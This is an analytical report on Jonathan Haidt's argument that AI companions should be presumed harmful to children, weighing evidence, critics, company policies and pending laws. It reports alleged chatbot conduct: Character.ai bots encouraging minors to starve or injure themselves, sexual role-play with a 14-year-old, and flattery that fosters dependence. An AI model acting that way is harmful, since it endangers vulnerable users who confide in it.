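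Kentucky's attorney general has also sued. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that a newly unredacted version of the complaint describes conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which bots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. If the allegations are true, serious failures continued after Sewell's death and after his mother's lawsuit had made the danger public. Oberoi could not reproduce the behavior in his own tests, but a journalist's brief trial could easily miss a rare failure.

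The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It has since chosen a buyer that plans to keep the platform running. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale, and hearings are due on December 7 and 8.

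### How often it happens

Sewell's case shows that a 14-year-old could carry on a sexual role-play with a chatbot on a popular app for months, and tell it that he was thinking of suicide, without any adult finding out. That is a grave failure whether or not the chatbot contributed to his death, which the case leaves unproven. But one case cannot show how often such failures happen.

The available numbers do not show how common harm from chatbots is among children either. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 250 people had contacted her organization since May 2024 about harms they blamed on chatbots, including suicide, delusions and dependency. But these people include adults, and they sought out a lawyer known for such cases, so they are not a representative sample. JURIST cites an OpenAI figure from October 2025 that about 1.2 million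 of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 0.15%, discuss suicide with it each week. That figure does not distinguish between conversations that helped and conversations that did harm.

Some people say chatbots helped them. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* cites a study in which over 90% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health support found them helpful. In the Replika survey, 30 students credited the app with stopping them from attempting suicide. These reports have the opposite weakness from Jain's list, because surveys leave out anyone who has died. To estimate the risk, researchers would need the companies' records of what minors write about suicide and how the bots reply, and a way to find out what happened to those children afterwards.

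## Who must prove what, and what Haidt wants done

Nobody yet knows how often chatbots harm children, and it could take years to find out. In their After Babel post of November 2025, Haidt and Rausch say that people should meanwhile assume technologies that "radically alter childhood" are harmful until someone shows them to be safe. This rule puts the burden of proof on the companies.

### The presumption of harm

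Haidt and Rausch believe that children got smartphones and social media before anyone had tested whether they were safe, and that many suffered for it. Some of the same companies are now building AI companions and putting them into dolls and stuffed animals. Scientists often take decades to agree that a product is harmful, and by then a generation will have grown up with it. Haidt and Rausch therefore want adults to set limits now and watch for early signs of harm.

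Haidt and Rausch add that "nobody can really explain why chatbots do the things they do". Programmers write the rules of a video game, but a language model's behaviour develops from its training data, and it may answer the same question differently each time. They ask readers to imagine that intelligent aliens land tomorrow and seem to want to help. Haidt and Rausch think we would keep children from playing with the aliens, and teenagers from falling in love with them, until we were highly confident that the aliens were safe.

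The thought experiment rightly shows that a friendly manner is poor evidence of safety. But the aliens' aims would be unknown, whereas companies build chatbots, choose what to reward in training and can change them at any time. Researchers can also run thousands of test conversations before a child has one. A product can be safe without being fully understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Uncertainty about how chatbots work is a good reason to test them, but it doesn't show that they would fail the tests.

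In his TED talk, Haidt called this attitude techno-skepticism and gave it three principles:

- Shield the developing brain until the end of puberty.
- In schools, put teachers, classmates and books ahead of devices.
- Be wary of letting minors form relationships with machines.

Haidt said that technology companies "have earned our distrust" and should have to prove their products safe, like "any other maker of potentially dangerous consumer products". US law comes closer to requiring this of medicines than of most consumer goods. A drug company needs approval before it can sell a new drug, but carmakers often discover defects in cars already on the road and then recall them.

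### The dispute over social media

Other researchers dispute Haidt's starting point, that social media did great harm. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed *The Anxious Generation* for the journal Nature. According to CJR, a magazine about journalism, she wrote that Haidt was telling parents a scary story "not supported by science". His graphs show teenagers' mental health getting worse as smartphones spread, but she objected that trend lines cannot show that the phones caused the decline. She gave a TED talk in April 2026, the same month as Haidt's. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, a fierce critic of Haidt, quotes her as saying that teenage violence, drinking and pregnancy have fallen to historic lows.

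Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, has argued that the measured effects are tiny. In 2019 he and Amy Orben analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* reports that digital technology use explained only 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did. That figure covers all digital technology and averages over all teenagers, so it could hide serious harm to a minority.

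Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who has criticized the campaign against violent video games, suspects a moral panic, or public fear that goes beyond the evidence. He told a columnist for Townhall (2025) that young people have become less violent and less likely to smoke or use drugs during the smartphone years. This is true but only partly relevant, because Haidt's main claim is about anxiety and depression. A teenager who spends her evenings alone with a phone may drink less and still be more depressed.

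Haidt has taken the charge of moral panic seriously for years. In an Atlantic essay about social media and democracy, he accepted that he might be caught up in one, but warned that companies benefit when researchers cannot agree, as tobacco companies once did. On September 23, 2026, After Babel published *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe For Teens*, by Nathan Witkin, Carmen Lim, Rausch and Haidt. In the subtitle, they promise to respond to people who "still claim that this is all just a moral panic".

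The fullest version of their case is the chapter that Haidt and Rausch wrote for the 2026 World Happiness Report. It separates two questions that often get mixed up. One is whether social media is reasonably safe for an adolescent to use, and the other is whether it helped cause the rise in mental illness in the 2010s. They argue that it is unsafe and that it did contribute to the rise. On safety they cite seven kinds of evidence:

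- surveys of young people
- surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians
- companies' internal documents
- studies that compare people at one point in time
- studies that follow people over time
- experiments in which people cut back on social media
- natural experiments, in which outside events change some people's access and not others'

This case is stronger than the one based on the trend lines Odgers criticized. Millions of teenagers could have bad experiences on an app, such as sexual harassment, even if its average effect on well-being were small. But as Haidt said in his talk, the experiments on cutting back usually involve young adults, which makes them weaker evidence about children.

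*The Case Against Social Media*, from After Babel, reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young woman known as KGM. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. These verdicts are serious findings about the companies' conduct, but one plaintiff's injuries cannot show how common such injuries are.

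Much of the remaining disagreement is about how large the harm is. Rausch told Fortune that he and Haidt might be "somewhat wrong" about how much of the change social media explains. In a December 2026 essay, Haidt still called social media one of the two leading drivers of the teenage mental health crisis. His co-author, the Stanford researcher Jeff Hancock, thinks social media harms some teenagers but also has benefits, and is only one of many causes of the crisis.

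### How far the AI warning depends on social media

If social media did little harm, Haidt would lose his main example of an untested technology hurting children on a large scale. Chatbots would look more like television and video games, which alarmed earlier generations of parents. This would most weaken his confident prediction that chatbots will replace human relationships, because studies of AI companions don't yet support it on their own.

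His demand for testing would hold up better. It requires only that companies cannot be trusted to judge the safety of their own products, not that social media caused an epidemic. Meta's internal rules on romantic chats with children are good evidence of that. Court papers released in October 2026 add to it by showing that Meta tried to stir up academics against Haidt, according to danah boyd (2026) in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*. She is a researcher who disagrees with Haidt herself. She says that many of his critics knew nothing of Meta's effort, and that people now unfairly doubt Odgers's sincerity. The papers are not evidence of who is right about social media.

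If companies can't be trusted to test their own chatbots, however, independent testing would address that problem. To justify keeping every companion away from every minor, Haidt also needs evidence that companions are dangerous, or an argument that the possible harm is too grave to risk.

### The costs of waiting for proof

Keeping a product from children harms those it would have helped. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that a ban would take away support at hours when a lonely teenager has nobody else to talk to. Ambrose notes that more than half of rural America is short of mental health professionals, and that some young people ask chatbots about sexuality or their health because they feel unsafe asking anyone they know. In the English student survey, only about 50 of those who had used a chatbot for mental health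 support had received no help from anywhere else, but a ban could hurt them most.

In a joint introduction in After Babel, Haidt and Rausch wrote that companies were again promising to reduce loneliness and support isolated children, although the industry's record was "terrible". That record is a reason to doubt the promises, but lonely teenagers would still need somewhere to turn during the years of testing that Haidt wants before any AI therapist reaches children. Testing the chatbots would also require letting some minors use them, so the rule would need an exception for trials.

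Age limits also affect adults, because a service cannot turn away minors without checking everyone's age. Ambrose points out that identity checks force adults to give up anonymity, and that some adults have no government ID. Software that estimates age from a face is less intrusive, and Ambrose cites one such service with a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds. That figure doesn't show how many adults the software would mistake for children.

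Haidt has also answered the objection that children will get around the rules. When the Townhall columnist said they would buy fake IDs, Haidt replied that teenagers can get an older brother to buy them beer, yet nobody thinks this is a reason to abolish the drinking age. He is right that a limit can be useful even if some children get around it, but it has to keep out a fair number of them to justify the burden on adults. Australia, which set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, is the main test so far. Dobud, a critic of Haidt, quotes him in *The Anxious Narrative* as saying that the law is "off to a good start". Dobud says that nearly 80% of children are still on social media and calls the law a failure.

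The hardest problem is that nobody has agreed on what a company would have to prove. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot discusses suicide safely, but they could need a decade to rule out Haidt's deeper fear, that children will grow up with fewer friends and weaker social skills. If a company has to show that its product has no long-term effect on a child's relationships, the presumption of harm would amount to a permanent ban.

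Haidt is working on ways to measure how safe social media platforms are. In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (2026), he and Hancock describe an independent survey that will regularly ask American teenagers about harmful experiences on each platform. They hope the results will let parents compare apps as car buyers compare safety ratings. A similar survey about chatbots could show which ones upset or frighten teenagers most. But it could produce results only after teenagers had started using the chatbots, and it would not set a standard that companies had to meet before releasing them.

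### What Haidt asks for

Haidt advises parents to avoid AI companions and AI toys and to choose ordinary toys, sports equipment and shared experiences that bring children closer to other people. To parents who worry their children will fall behind, he says AI is so easy to use that nobody needs a ten-year head start.

Haidt wants schools to rely on people and books. He argues that they should never have put laptops and tablets on every desk without extensive testing, and that they are about to repeat the mistake with AI. His main example is Sweden, which digitized its classrooms early, saw test scores fall, and announced a return to textbooks in 2023. He admits he cannot prove the devices caused the decline.

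Haidt wants companies to prove that a product is safe before they release it to children and to take responsibility if it does harm. He wants lawmakers to show the same skepticism he asks of parents and to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. But he does not say in the TED talk or the After Babel post which agency should judge the companies' proof or what tests it should use.

Gaia Bernstein, the law professor who wrote for After Babel in 2025, has worked out such a scheme, though it is her proposal, not Haidt's. In *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a Brookings policy brief, she proposes that companies get approval before launching a new companion. They would have to show that it has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. For companions already on sale, she wants a regulator that can order recalls. Companies would have to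 report harms and changes in how people use their products, and could often fix a fault with a software update, as some carmakers already do.

Bernstein argues that bills to keep minors away from companions amount to recalls, because a company could redesign its product and bring it back. The comparison is useful but strained, because a recall usually follows the discovery of a defect in a particular product, while these bills would remove a whole category. She acknowledges that no US agency has the power to recall a companion. Under present law, a company that wanted to prove its chatbot safe would have no official body to prove it to.

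### Laws and company rules so far

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, instead regulates products that children already use. As Ambrose describes it, companies must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, refer users to crisis services and report each year on how often they do so. They must also remind minors every three hours to take a break. Eight other states have similar rules on suicidal conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, that would have barred minors from companion chatbots.

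New York came closer to what Haidt wants. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the state legislature passed S 9051 in June. The bill would forbid companies to offer companions to anyone under 18 and allow fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Ambrose still described it as a proposal in August.

The nearest federal equivalent is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from his office, it would ban companions that simulate relationships or emotional interactions with minors, which could plausibly include a talking teddy bear. The bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April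 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it by the end of June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026).

The House passed its own package of child safety bills on June 29. Ambrose notes that the package includes rules on chatbots but exempts shopping assistants on retail websites. A Senate committee later advanced four competing bills. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

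Some companies have acted without waiting for Congress. In August 2026, OpenAI set limits for teen accounts that rule out romance and professed feelings. These limits partly meet Haidt's demand that nothing should tell a child that it understands or cares. ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as how old the account is and when it is active, and an adult wrongly classed as a minor can correct the error with a selfie. Ambrose reports that Meta lets teenagers talk to its AI characters only if a parent approves. Both companies set these rules themselves and could loosen them, so neither measure meets Haidt's standard of proof.

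Haidt has clearly influenced social media law. Even his critics Grimes and Ohakpougwu, in *Panic First, Evidence Later* (2026), credit his book with helping to bring about Australia's age limit and a wave of restrictions in American states. His influence on chatbot bills is much harder to establish. An advocate of technology regulation told Wake Up To Politics (*Congress never regulated social media*) that members of Congress don't want to repeat the mistakes they made with social media. Haidt makes the same argument, but so do many others.

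### The case for narrower rules

Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. Its donors have included Google and Meta, which both make chatbots. Ambrose supports some intervention, including crisis referrals, better parental controls and more research on children. Ambrose would let parents mark a device as belonging to a child and require apps with age-restricted content to check for that mark, rather than have everyone's age checked. Ambrose also argues that comparisons with tobacco fail because every cigarette contains the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots differ widely.

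That last argument is a good reason not to treat all chatbots alike, but it is also a reason to test each one. Bernstein says children routinely get around parental controls. The controls also do little for a child whose parents don't know what an app is for, as was the case with Sewell Setzer's mother.

ITIF also wants lawmakers to distinguish companions from general-purpose chatbots, so that rules about emotional attachment don't cover customer service bots. Few people would object to exempting those, but ChatGPT is a harder case because teenagers confide in it whatever its maker intended. Technology companies have a stake in the definition too. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they are trying to shape state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

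The two sides disagree most sharply about flattery. Bernstein wants regulators to be able to make companies remove it. Ambrose opposes such rules and cites a study in Science that found people prefer flattering chatbots even when the advice is bad. Bernstein appears to cite the same study, whose title says that flattering AI "promotes dependence". Companies provide flattery because people like it, but that preference isn't evidence that flattery is good for a 13-year-old.

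*AI Chatbots* (2026), by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, recommends a course between these positions. It proposes regulating chatbots' design features rather than what they may say, and requiring companies to disclose enough for outsiders to study the effects. Legislators would then review how the law had worked. Children would keep using chatbots while researchers gathered evidence, an experiment Haidt wants to prevent.
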